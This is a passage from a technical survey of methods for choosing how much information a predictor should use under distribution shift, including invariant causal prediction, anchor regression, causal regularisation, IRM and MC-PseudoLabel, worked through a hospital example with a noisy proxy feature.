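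### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, object that many popular tests of robustness contain no shift that disrupts the misleading features, so they don't penalize a model for relying on them. A sign of such a test is that the models that are most accurate in the familiar environment are also the most accurate in the new one. The 16 tabular tasks show much the same pattern across feature sets.

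The running example supports the reasoning behind the objection, because someone who tested only changes in the mean of A or U, and never a noisier Z, might conclude that proxies are always safe.

When the models that are most accurate in the training environment are also the most accurate in new ones, this may partly reflect which models researchers chose to compare. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found real data where models with higher accuracy in the training environment had lower accuracy in the new one. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases by examining too narrow a selection of models.

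To see how this can happen, take predictors of the form A + w(A + Z) and let Z have extra noise of variance 4 in the new hospital. The risks are

source: (1 − w)² + w² + 1

new hospital: (1 − w)² + 5w² + 1.

As w rises from 0 to 1/6, the risk falls from 2 to 1.72 in the source and from 2 to 1.83 in the new hospital. As w rises further to 1/2, the source risk falls to 1.5, but the risk in the new hospital rises to 2.5. The range of weights a study includes therefore determines whether it finds that the two risks move together or in opposite directions. An analyst who chose w to minimize source risk would pick 1/2, the worst of these weights for the new hospital.

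Nastl and Hardt chose their models by accuracy in the familiar environments. If anything, that should have put the full set of features at a disadvantage, since it favours the models that rely most on any misleading features. The full set still did better in the new environments, so criticism of this selection method doesn't overturn their main finding. But other models with all the features might have done even better in the new environments despite being somewhat less accurate in the familiar ones, and this method would not have selected them.

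They also state that their findings "don't contradict the theory", which concerns the worst case. Suppose the data contain every cause of the outcome, and the new environment can change the features by any amount but not how the causes produce the outcome. Then a predictor based on the causes has the lowest possible worst-case error. When the changes are mild, a predictor that uses more features can easily do better. In the running example, {A} has the better worst case when Z gets noisier, but {A, Z} still predicts better when the extra noise is small.

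Nastl and Hardt found similar results in simulations. They generated data with causes of the outcome, effects of the outcome and features merely correlated with it, then shifted each part by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all the features worked best unless the shift was large and affected only the effects of the outcome, in which case using only the causes worked better.

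They offer one possible reason why the full set did so well. If the environments are reweightings of each other, the classifier that makes the fewest errors in one also makes the fewest in the others. This is true under covariate shift, but not always when the weights also depend on the outcome. The argument therefore covers the shifts under which extra features are safe anyway, and does not show how common those shifts are.

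Nastl and Hardt think the burden of proof is on supporters of causal methods, who should produce real datasets where these methods succeed. That is a fair demand of anyone who recommends such methods for general use. Nastl and Hardt's results are less useful to an analyst concerned with one particular hospital, because many of the 16 tasks divide a single survey by region, race or education. Everyone in such a survey answers the same questions on the same form, so changes like a less precise laboratory machine or a different scale for head station hardly occur. The results are good evidence about moving a model to different people, but much weaker evidence about moving it to a place that measures or records them differently.

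## How can labelled data from several environments set the level?

An analyst who has outcomes from several hospitals can check which relationships between features and outcomes differ across hospitals, instead of guessing which features are causes. The strictest methods use this check to keep or drop each feature, while others use it to decide how much weight each feature should get.

### Testing every subset of features

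Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some subset S* of the features predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment. In the linear version, the outcome is a weighted sum of the features in S* plus a constant and noise that is independent of those features. The weights, the constant and the noise distribution are the same in every environment, but the features may change in any way.

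The analyst doesn't know S*. Invariant causal prediction looks for it in three steps:

1. For each subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether a single set of weights and a single noise distribution fit all the environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that belong to every subset kept.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in cells with a knockout than in cells without one, so the test rejects the empty subset. Among cells with the same activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing that gene passes.

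The third step protects against false discoveries. If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, S* is among the kept subsets with probability at least 95%. In that case, no feature outside S* can belong to every kept subset. This guarantee holds even if the analyst doesn't know what changed between the environments.

In the running example, suppose the analyst has data from the source hospital, a second hospital where Z has extra noise, and a third where A varies more. The table compares the second and third with the source.

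| Subset | Z gets extra noise | A varies more | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | same | different | no |
| {A} | same | same | yes |
| {Z} | same | different | no |
| {A, Z} | different | same | no |

The empty subset fails because a more variable A makes Y more variable. Z alone fails because its link to Y through U no longer cancels its link through A. Only {A} passes, so the method returns A.

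With data from only the source and the second hospital, the empty subset, {A} and {Z} would all pass. They have no feature in common, so the method would return no features, even though {A} is invariant and useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, note that the intersection is often empty. Instead of intersecting the subsets that pass, they calculate a probability for each subset, which is higher when the pooled distribution of Y given that subset fits every environment well.

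Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y form an invariant set if other variables change across environments but the equation for Y does not. Their main results also assume that no hidden confounder affects Y. The hidden cause U does not break invariance in the table, because its distribution stays the same and it is independent of A. If the mean of U changed across environments, none of the four subsets would be invariant. Shifts like this may be one reason why Nastl and Hardt found no invariant set on four of their six tasks.

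### Why causes are the worst-case choice

The case for dropping a useful proxy like Z rests on the worst case. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, write the problem for linear predictors as

min_b max_{F ∈ 𝓕} E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²],

where b contains the weights and 𝓕 is the collection of environments the analyst wants to guard against. If 𝓕 contains only the training distribution, the solution is ordinary least squares. If the data come from a linear causal model and 𝓕 contains every possible intervention on the features, however large, the solution is the causal weights.

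The running example shows why. If an intervention can set Z to any value, it can make the error of a predictor aA + bZ arbitrarily large unless b is zero. When b is zero, the error is U + (1 − a)A + e_Y, which an intervention on A can make arbitrarily large unless a is 1. This leaves the predictor A, whose risk is 2 under all these interventions.

The result depends on which variables can change. If the mean of U can shift by any amount, the risk of the predictor A is unbounded. The predictor 2A + Z does better. Since A + Z equals U + e_Z, its error is e_Y − e_Z, which doesn't involve U, so its risk is 2 whatever the distribution of U. When the hidden cause can shift, the worst-case choice therefore relies more on the proxy than the source-fitted predictor does.

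The best level also depends on the size of the changes, as Nastl and Hardt's simulations showed, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that shifts in practice are seldom arbitrarily large. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. In the training data, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, but the proportions vary between environments. A classifier that ignores the background is the best choice if every cow in the new photographs stands on sand. If more than half of the cows still stand on grass, it may do worse than one that uses the background.

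### A weight between all and nothing

The predictors A and 2A + Z both have the form

f = A + w(A + Z),

with w equal to 0 and 1. The source-fitted predictor has w = 1/2. If Z has extra noise of variance q, the risk is

1 + (1 − w)² + w²(1 + q).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives a best weight of 1/(2 + q). For q = 4, that is 1/6, which was also the best weight for the noisier hospital in the earlier calculation.

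For any nonzero weight, the risk rises with the variance of the extra noise. The weight 1/(2 + q) therefore also has the lowest worst-case risk if the analyst knows only that this variance will be between 0 and q. If the variance exceeds q, this weight still does better than dropping Z as long as the variance is below 2q + 2.

| Weight w | Best for extra noise of variance | Source risk | Risk when q = 4 | Beats dropping Z below |
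|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 6 |
| 1/6 | 4 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 10 |
| 1/10 | 8 | 1.82 | 1.86 | 18 |

Halving the weight from 1/2 to 1/4 gives most of the protection at q = 4 and raises the source risk by only 0.13. All these predictors formally use the level {A, Z}, but a smaller weight reduces Z's effect on the prediction, so the analyst can choose from a continuous range instead of two levels.

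The risk above is the source risk plus qw². Rothenhäusler and colleagues state the general version, in which every feature may pick up independent measurement error of variance up to γ and the worst-case risk is the training risk plus γ times the sum of the squared weights. Minimising this worst-case risk is ridge regression, which analysts commonly use to prevent overfitting. Here the penalty protects against the added measurement error, so it would remain useful with unlimited data.

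This calculation requires the analyst to know that the change will be in the noise on Z. Several methods instead estimate the kind of change from the training environments and use a parameter only for its size.

### Anchor regression

An anchor is a variable from outside the system that makes the data differ, such as a label for the hospital or the period. Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the prediction error, and let r̄ be the part of it that is a linear function of the anchor. With hospital labels as the anchor, r̄ is the average error in the patient's hospital. Anchor regression minimises

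E[(r − r̄)²] + γE[r̄²].

The first term measures errors within hospitals and the second measures differences between them. At γ = 1 the sum is the ordinary squared error. As γ grows, the method puts more weight on making the average error zero in every hospital.

Suppose two equally large training hospitals differ only in the mean of U, which is −1 in one and 1 in the other. For the predictor A + w(A + Z), the objective becomes

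1 + w² + (1 − w)²(1 + γ).

This equals the risk in a hospital where the mean of U is √γ, so setting γ to 4 prepares the predictor for a shift twice as large as those in the training data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, the predictor fitted with a given γ minimises the worst-case risk over shifts up to a strength set by γ, in the directions in which the anchor moves the training data.

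The best weight here is (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is 5/6 at γ = 4. If the new hospital's mean of U is 2, this weight has a risk of 1.83, compared with 2.5 for the source-fitted predictor and 6 for A. Anchor regression makes the predictor more robust here by putting more weight on the proxy.

As γ goes to infinity, the solution becomes 2A + Z. This would be the causal predictor if the anchor affected Y only through the features, as economists usually assume when they use instrumental variables. In this example, the anchor acts through the hidden cause. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow for that and give up the causal interpretation but keep the protection.

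For normally distributed data, the method also minimises a quantile of the error, so the analyst can choose γ by choosing a quantile. The mean squared error at a given value of the anchor is the within-part plus r̄². Since r̄ is normal with mean zero, r̄² is below 3.84 times its average in 95% of cases. Setting γ = 3.84 therefore minimises the 95th percentile of this error across anchor values. Ordinary least squares, with γ = 1, minimises the 68th percentile.

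Using hospital labels as the anchor doesn't help if the hospitals differ only in the noise on Z. The average error is then zero in every hospital for any w, so changing γ has no effect.

### Causal regularisation

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, compare the averages of squares and products in two environments, so their method can also detect a change in noise. It minimises

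½[R₁(b) + R₂(b)] + (γ/2)D(b),

where R₁ and R₂ are the risks in the two environments. The penalty D(b) is the squared distance of b from the weights at which a small change would affect both risks equally. Directions in which the features differ more between the environments count for more in this distance.

Suppose the two environments are the source and a hospital where Z has extra noise of variance 4. D is then 4w², and the objective equals the source risk plus 2(1 + γ)w², which is the risk when the extra noise has variance 2(1 + γ). With γ = 0, this variance is the average for the two hospitals, and Z gets a weight of 1/4. With γ = 1, it is the variance at the noisier hospital, and the weight is 1/6. With γ = 3, it is twice that variance, and the weight is 1/10. If the hospitals differed in the mean of U instead, the same formula would move the weight towards 1, because the data determine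 the direction of the change and γ sets only its size.

Berarducci and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst-case risk over a set of distributions that grows with γ. Their proof requires only finite second moments, so the outcome need not depend linearly on the features. The limiting weights for large γ need not be causal. In one of their simulations, where an intervention shifts the outcome directly, the limiting weights are 0.44 and −0.92, while the causal weights are 1 and 0.

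They choose γ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the training data and keeping the value with the smallest D on the rest. This criterion measures stability but does not weigh it against accuracy. With unlimited data, D shrinks towards zero as γ grows, so the criterion would always select the largest value, and only sampling error leads it to select a smaller one. In two of their simulations it selected 30, the largest value they tried.

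In a test on human retinal cells, they predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. They trained on 11,485 untreated cells and 1,120 cells in which researchers had intervened on one of four predictor genes, then tested on 417 other interventions. Ordinary least squares had the lower error in 75.3% of these new environments, usually by a small amount, while causal regularisation was better by a larger margin in a few. When they trained on only 100 cells from each environment, least squares had the lower error in 22.8%.

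With the full data, predictions are slightly worse in most environments and much better in some, as one would expect from protection against rare, large shifts. The improvement with small samples may have another cause. Berarducci and colleagues attribute it partly to the sampling error of least squares, which many penalties reduce. A comparison with ridge regression would show how much the differences between environments contributed to the improvement.

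### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation for models, such as neural networks, that build their own features from raw data. The method minimises the total training risk while requiring one prediction rule on top of the learned features to be optimal in every training environment, which is how they define invariance.

This is hard to solve, because checking the constraint means solving another optimisation problem in each environment. A practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. As Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, present it, the objective is

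Σ_e { R_e(f) + λ[dR_e(cf)/dc at c = 1]² }.

The derivative is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the risk in environment e. When Z has extra noise of variance 4, the source-fitted predictor is overconfident and would do better with its outputs multiplied by 0.6. The derivative is 2, so the penalty is 4λ. With w = 1/6, the penalty is zero in the noisy hospital but 0.05λ in the source hospital, where the predictor is slightly too cautious. The predictor A has no penalty in either hospital, so a large enough λ pushes the weight on Z towards zero.

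λ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and this kind of stability, but it does not correspond to a shift of a known size. In practice, analysts have to tune it. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, warn that the results can be sensitive to tuning and to the starting point of the optimisation. They add that the method does not generally recover the causes, even in linear settings.

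The method also has a weak record in practice. According to Yoshida and Naganuma, by 2024 no version generally beat well-tuned pooled training in new environments. In their tests with coloured digits, versions with higher accuracy in the new environment had lower accuracy in the training environments. A loss of training accuracy alone doesn't show that the models failed to find invariant features, though Yoshida and Naganuma take this pattern as a sign that they did. In the running example, the invariant predictor A also has a higher source risk than the predictor that uses Z.

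A better test is whether a model's calibration error is the same in every environment. On this test, a version that also penalises the variance of the learned features did best. Limiting the information a model passes on may therefore help it become invariant, although average calibration errors can be equal across environments even when the errors at particular predictions differ.

### A separate charge for each unstable feature

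The invariance-guided regularisation of Gu and colleagues sets a different penalty for each feature. It minimises

average training risk + γ Σ_j v_j|b_j|,

where b_j is the weight on feature j and v_j measures how unstable that feature is. To calculate v_j, the method takes every subset of at most k features that includes j. For each subset it measures how much the best linear predictions differ between environments, and v_j is the smallest of these differences. A feature that belongs to at least one small invariant subset therefore incurs no penalty.

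For the three hospitals from the table of subsets, with noise of variance 4 on Z in the second hospital, A incurs no penalty because {A} is invariant. Z incurs one because neither {Z} nor {A, Z} is invariant. Pooled training gives Z a weight of w = 0.3. As γ rises, w falls linearly to zero and stays there. Penalties on squared weights, by contrast, shrink a weight but never make it exactly zero.

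At γ = 0 the method is pooled least squares. For a large enough γ it gives the invariant solution, provided the environments differ enough and each invariant feature belongs to an invariant subset of at most k features. A larger k makes the second condition easier to meet but requires more computation. In this example, the method would fail without the third hospital, because Z alone would be equally useless in the remaining two, so it would look stable and incur no penalty.

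Gu and colleagues choose the γ that gives the lowest squared error on a separate validation environment. They tested the method on the daily returns of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group, using the returns of other large American companies as features. They trained on two periods of 100 days, chose γ on the next 200 days, and tested on four later periods of 100 days. They fixed k at 2 and report similar results for k = 1 and k = 3.

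The table gives R² in the worst of the four test periods, averaged over 100 repetitions. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain, and a negative value means predicting zero every day would have been more accurate.

| Method | American Tower | Simon Property |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance-guided regularisation | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| Anchor regression | −0.199 | −0.018 |

These values are small, with standard deviations of 0.074 and 0.039 across the repetitions, but even a small positive value in the worst period is hard to achieve when relationships change so much. Gu and colleagues also tuned anchor regression on the validation period, so it had the same opportunity to adapt. However, all the repetitions use the same stretch of market history, so the results are weak evidence about other periods.

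### What the validation environment decides

Using a whole environment for validation is important because pooled training would do best, apart from overfitting, on patients held out at random from the training hospitals. An analyst who validated on those patients would choose no protection.

The choice of validation environment is also an assumption about the target. In the running example, if Z has extra noise of variance 4 in the validation hospital, the analyst will choose a weight of about 1/6. This works well if the next hospital is similar. If the extra noise there has variance 12, the risk is 2.06, and dropping Z would have been slightly better. MC-PseudoLabel, the algorithm that Wu, Cui and colleagues built on their information-filter result, has no trade-off parameter, but it also uses the available environments to learn which relationships are stable.

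### The search for an invariant set is hard

Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and fifty have about 10¹⁵.

Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any invariant subset with nonzero weights exists is NP-hard, even for a linear model with two environments and exact knowledge of all the variances and covariances. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

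The proof converts logic puzzles into questions about invariance. Each puzzle consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and solving it means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Three variables can take eight combinations of values, seven of which satisfy a given clause. The proof creates a feature for each of these seven combinations in every clause, plus one extra feature. It then sets the covariances so that an invariant subset must contain exactly one of the seven features from each clause, and the combinations they represent must not contradict each other. Such a subset exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

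A fast method for finding invariant subsets would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The problem stays hard when at most one invariant subset exists, and even when an approximate answer is enough.

This result covers the worst case, and real data may be easier. Zhang and colleagues use branch-and-bound, which rules out whole groups of subsets without testing each one and gives a bound on how far its answer is from the best possible. The search could still take exponentially long on some data. Knight and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a number between 0 and 1, which makes the calculation much faster. Their objective can have several local minima, so the method may miss the best solution. They used it to predict end-stage kidney disease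 from American health records, and report that it performed best of the methods they compared when tested on environments outside the training data.

### Perfect fit can rule out invariance

Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly, which makes several of these penalties zero. If every training error is zero, the average error is zero in every hospital, and so is the anchor regression penalty. The IRMv1 penalty is also zero under squared loss, because rescaling perfect predictions can only make them worse. The model may still rely on a feature whose meaning will change.

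In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that the difficulty is not limited to particular penalties. They study linear classifiers with more features than training cases. One pattern in the features indicates the label in the same way in every environment, while a second pattern's link to the label varies between environments and can reverse.

They show that in some such settings, any method that classifies every training case correctly by a clear margin will, with a probability of at least 99%, rely so much on the second pattern that its error in the worst environment is 50% or more, no better than guessing. In the same settings, a simple two-stage method that does not require a perfect fit finds a classifier with a low error in every environment.

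In these settings, there is a classifier that fits perfectly and is invariant, but no method can reliably distinguish it from the others using the training data. Wald, Yona and colleagues constructed the settings to prove the theorem, so it does not imply that every perfectly fitted network will fail. It does mean that adding an invariance penalty to a network and then training it to a perfect fit does not, in general, guarantee invariance.

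### Shifts that the training environments don't contain

Labelled data can show only the changes that occurred between the hospitals in the data. Zhang and colleagues note that most methods of this kind need training environments that differ enough. Otherwise, the methods may select some features that are not causes.

Suppose all the training hospitals send their samples to the same laboratory and differ only in how much A varies. Then both {A} and {A, Z} are invariant across the hospitals. Anchor regression, causal regularisation, invariant risk minimisation and invariance-guided regularisation do not penalise the source-fitted predictor, so each keeps its weight of 1/2 on Z, whatever the value of the method's parameter. Invariant causal prediction returns only A, because A is the only feature in both invariant subsets.

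The analyst cannot tell from the data which answer is better, because that depends on the new hospital's laboratory. They would need to learn about the laboratory from another source.

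## Can an algorithm find the level without a trade-off parameter?

Most methods that use labelled data from several hospitals have a parameter, such as γ or λ, whose best value depends on how different the next hospital will be. MC-PseudoLabel, an algorithm by Wu and colleagues, has no such parameter. It starts with a trained model and repeatedly changes the training labels to try to make the model pass the tests defined by a chosen class of outcome-dependent grouping functions.

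### The steps

The algorithm usually starts with a model from pooled training and repeats four steps:

1. Round the model's predictions and sort the training cases into bins that share a prediction.
2. Within each bin, fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the grouping functions.
3. Give each case its fitted value from this regression as a new label, or pseudolabel.
4. Retrain the model to predict the pseudolabels from the features alone.

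If the model already passes every grouping function, the functions don't help to predict the outcome within a bin, so the pseudolabels equal the model's predictions and retraining changes nothing. If a function does help, the pseudolabels differ from the predictions and retraining changes the model.

In each round, the algorithm compares the squared error of the predictions with that of the pseudolabels. It stops when the gap no longer shrinks.

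Wu and colleagues prove that a small gap guarantees approximate multicalibration. If the gap is at most α/B, the mean squared multicalibration error is at most α for every function in the class whose square never exceeds B. With two training environments of equal size, the density ratios are at most 2, so B is 4. For outcomes between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.0001 then gives an α of 0.0004, and recalibration could lower the risk in either environment by at most 0.04.

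However, the algorithm stops once the gap no longer shrinks, even if the gap is still large. An analyst should therefore check the gap's size before relying on the result.

### One round in the running example

Suppose an analyst wants a predictor that is robust to changes in the laboratory value Z. A suitable grouping function measures how far Z is above the value that A and Y together would suggest:

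h = Z − (Y − 3A)/2.

The source-fitted predictor f₀ = (3A + Z)/2 fails this function. Among patients with the same prediction, the outcome is lower by 2/3 for each unit of h. The regression in step 2 therefore gives the pseudolabel

(4/3)f₀ − (2/3)h = A + Y/3.

Z has cancelled out. It still helps to predict the pseudolabel, because the pseudolabel contains Y, but it matters less than before. Retraining replaces Y with its best prediction from A and Z, so the new predictor is

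A + f₀/3 = 1.5A + Z/6.

One round has cut the weight on Z from 1/2 to 1/6. The table shows further rounds, assuming unlimited data and exact arithmetic. The last two columns give the risk in a hospital where Z has extra noise of variance 4 and in one where the mean of U has moved by 2.

| Rounds | Predictor | Gap | Source risk | Noisier Z | Shifted U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5A + 0.5Z | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
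| 1 | 1.5A + 0.167Z | 0.089 | 1.83 | 1.94 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 1.15A + 0.035Z | 0.009 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 5.67 |
| limit | A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

### Why the source risk can rise

Ordinary multicalibration boosting never raises the risk on its training data. When the grouping functions depend only on the features, the fitted values from step 2 can directly replace the old predictions. They are at least as accurate, because the regression could have returned the old prediction for everyone in the bin. Conversely, *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes a predictor as having a low multicalibration error exactly when replacing its predictions with functions from the class would not lower its squared error.

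MC-PseudoLabel can't use its fitted values as predictions, because they depend on the outcome, which nobody knows for a new patient. The pseudolabel A + Y/3 has a squared error of 1 in the source, lower than the 1.5 of f₀, but only because it includes part of the outcome. Retraining removes that part, and the squared error rises to 1.83. Further rounds raise it towards 2, the error of a predictor without Z.

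### The convergence theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's predictor converges to f_Φ in one setting. They divide the features into Φ, which the final predictor should use, and the rest, Ψ. The proof assumes that the features and the outcome are jointly normal, and that the algorithm starts from E[Y | X] and doesn't round. The algorithm's grouping functions are all the linear functions of the features and the outcome that belong to H₂(Φ), the class of functions whose average given Φ and Y is constant. After t rounds, the predictor's distance from f_Φ has shrunk in proportion to Mᵗ.

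When Ψ is a single feature, M is its squared partial correlation with Y given Φ. In the running example, with Φ = {A},

M = Cov(Y, Z | A)² / [Var(Y | A) Var(Z | A)] = 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

Each later round therefore cuts the remaining distance from the predictor A to about a quarter.

The number of features affects the rate only through M. If Ψ adds no information about Y once Φ is known, M is zero and the starting model is already f_Φ. The more informative Ψ is, the closer M is to 1 and the slower the algorithm. With M = 0.9, reducing the distance to a tenth of its starting value takes about 22 rounds.

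The algorithm's result also depends on where it starts. Any calibrated predictor that uses only Φ, including the constant 0, passes every test in the class, so an algorithm that started from 0 would stay there.

The theorem also requires that Φ help predict Y, a condition Wu and colleagues don't state. In the running example, Z alone doesn't help predict Y, so f_Φ is 0 when Φ = {Z}. The grouping function for this level is A + (Z − Y)/3. Among patients with the same prediction v from f₀, A + Z/3 equals 2v/3, so the function equals (2v − Y)/3. A regression on it recovers Y exactly, so the pseudolabels are the original outcomes, and retraining returns f₀ every time instead of moving towards 0. The last step of the proof rescales the predictions to fit Y, which fails when their limit is a constant.

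A more important limitation is that the theorem assumes the analyst has already chosen Φ. The function h above came from the level {A}. With the class for {A, Z}, which contains only constants, the algorithm would have kept f₀. The theorem shows that the algorithm can reach a given level but not that it can find the right one, so it doesn't conflict with the proof that finding an invariant subset is NP-hard.

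Reaching {A} isn't always desirable either. When Z has extra noise of variance 4, the predictor A + (A + Z)/6 has a risk of 1.83, lower than the limit of 2. After one round, the algorithm's predictor also gives Z a weight of 1/6, but it gives A too much weight, which adds 0.11 to its risk. If the mean of U shifts instead, every round makes the predictions worse.

### Where the grouping functions come from

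In practice, when the training cases have environment labels, Wu and colleagues train a classifier to predict the environment from the features and the outcome, rather than starting from a known Φ. Its estimated probabilities are proportional to the density ratios. The grouping functions are weighted sums of these probabilities, so step 2 is a linear regression with one weight per environment.

This approach aims for a predictor calibrated in every training environment, which the equivalence theorem links to invariance. But the convergence theorem doesn't cover this approach, because the estimated probabilities are generally not linear. For instance, if two hospitals differ only in the noise on Z, their density ratios depend on the size of h but not on its sign.

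There may also be no predictor that passes. In the earlier example of two hospitals with illness rates of 85% and 95%, the classifier can distinguish patients only by their outcome, so it gives one probability to all the well patients and another to all the ill ones. A regression on these two probabilities recovers the outcome exactly, so the algorithm returns the original prediction of 0.9. The gap stays at 0.09, the full variance of the outcome, so an analyst who looked at it would see a problem.

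For data without environment labels, Wu and colleagues assume that a model makes larger errors on cases from a hidden minority group. They fit a simple model and use its squared error on each case as the grouping function, along with a constant.

This design detects a problem only if the hard cases have higher or lower outcomes, on average, than other cases with the same prediction. In the running example, the errors of f₀ are symmetric. If f₀ is also the model that identifies the hard cases, their outcomes are above the prediction as often as below it, and their average outcome still equals the prediction. The algorithm would then leave f₀ unchanged, however unreliable Z might become in other environments.

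### Results on three datasets

Wu and colleagues compared the algorithm with pooled training and other robust methods on three regression tasks. For each method they tried 20 random settings and kept the one that did best on held-out data from the training distribution. The table gives means and standard errors on the test data. The last column gives results for a model trained on data from the target.

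| Task | Pooled training | Best other robust method | MC-PseudoLabel | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome (error) | 0.487 ± 0.009 | 0.455 ± 0.005 | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.332 ± 0.001 |
| PovertyMap (correlation) | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| VesselPower (error, megawatts) | 1.92 ± 0.23 | 1.69 ± 0.18 | 1.61 ± 0.20 | 1.18 ± 0.01 |

Errors are root mean squared errors, so lower is better, while a higher correlation is better.

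The income result is the strongest. The models were trained on Californians in science, protective services and education, and tested on people in the military. Average incomes are similar across the four groups, but the correlation between income and weekly working hours is between 0.38 and 0.59 in the training occupations and −0.30 in the military. MC-PseudoLabel closed 38% of the gap between pooled training and a model trained on the target, and the next best method closed 21%.

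The standard errors for income come from three repeats with different random seeds, all tested on the military. They measure how much the results vary by chance in training, but not how well the algorithm would do on another occupation. A reversed correlation is also the kind of change for which giving up information helps most.

PovertyMap uses satellite images to estimate how poor an area is. The training environments are urban and rural areas, the test areas are in other countries, and the score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations. The improvement over pooled training is well within the error.

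The choice of environments may explain this. An image usually shows whether an area is urban or rural, so the outcome adds little to the environment classifier's predictions. The grouping functions then depend almost entirely on the features, and the algorithm would discard little information. Differences between urban and rural areas may also be a poor guide to differences between countries. Even so, all the other robust methods did worse than pooled training on this task.

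The VesselPower task is to predict a merchant ship's power consumption from navigation and weather data. The training data have no environment labels, so Wu and colleagues used the hard-sample design. The test data differ from the training data in time and wind speed, and a physics simulation produced the outcomes. The algorithm had the lowest average error, but its standard-error range overlaps with those of pooled training and several other methods.

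In a separate simulation, the outcome was the sum of nine causes plus noise. The outcome also affected a tenth feature, and the sign of that effect reversed in the test environment. Most competing methods did well only when their trade-off parameter was within a narrow range, and the best value varied between methods. MC-PseudoLabel roughly matched their best results without such a parameter.

### How much tuning remains?

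Selecting settings on data from the training distribution tends to switch off the protection of methods that have a trade-off parameter, which favours a method without one. Wu and colleagues also report results with settings chosen on target data. MC-PseudoLabel still had the lowest average error for income, at 0.411 ± 0.011, but Group DRO was close at 0.433 ± 0.013. On the remaining two tasks, other methods were ahead by margins well within the error.

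Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from not needing target data for tuning. This is useful in itself because a hospital choosing a model rarely has outcomes from its own patients. On VesselPower, validation error explained 96% of the variation in test error among MC-PseudoLabel models, compared with 50% for pooled training, so the best model on the source data would usually have been a good one for the target. This evidence comes from a single dataset.

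Wu and colleagues say the algorithm "introduces no extra hyperparameters" to trade risk against robustness. That is true of the formula, but the choice of grouping functions sets the level of information. Users have to decide what counts as an environment, and grouping Californians by occupation prepares a model for different shifts than grouping them by county. They also have to choose the environment classifier or the simple model that finds hard cases.

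The result also depends on the features. If the records include the hospital's name, the classifier can identify the hospital without using the outcome. E[Y | X] then passes for every grouping function, because it can make separate predictions for each hospital. It is calibrated at every training hospital but may not be at a new one. The same can happen when the name is left out, since neural networks can often identify where an X-ray came from.

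The number of bins matters less than the number of rounds. In all their experiments, Wu and colleagues started with ten bins and added more as long as 90% of the cases were in bins with at least 30 cases. Each round in the running example moves the predictor from {A, Z} towards {A}, so the stopping rule, and the noise in the data that triggers it, also influence how much of Z remains.

### Later work

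No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments or developed a direct successor to the algorithm. Wu and colleagues left yes-or-no outcomes to future work, although many clinical models predict them.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has instead improved ordinary multicalibration. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) removes the need to sort predictions into bins. *MCGrad* (2025) adapts multicalibration to web-scale data, and *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) studies when such methods converge. Ye and Li extend the guarantees for new environments, but only under covariate shift.

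Some of these advances might make MC-PseudoLabel faster or less dependent on rounding. They don't help choose a level of information, because E[Y | X] passes every grouping function that depends only on the features.

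## Can unlabelled data from the new environment set the level?

Every method so far sets the level of information before the model reaches the new hospital. At that point the analyst often knows more, because the hospital records its patients' ages and laboratory values long before their outcomes are known. These unlabelled data can't show directly how the outcome depends on the features, but they may contain indirect evidence of what has changed.

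In the running example, dropping Z lowers the risk once extra noise on Z raises its variance to more than 4 above A's, and the analyst can calculate both variances from the features alone. Extra variation in A or a shift in the mean of U leaves the difference between the variances at 2, as in the source environment, and neither change makes Z harmful. An analyst who knew that one of these three changes had occurred could therefore decide correctly whether to keep Z without observing any outcomes.

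### Learning a rule from several environments

Analysts will rarely have such a formula. Environment-adaptive covariate selection, the algorithm that Zuo and Wang propose, learns a rule of this kind from labelled training environments:

1. For each candidate subset of the features, fit one predictor to the pooled training data and keep it fixed.
2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for instance by their standard deviations and correlations.
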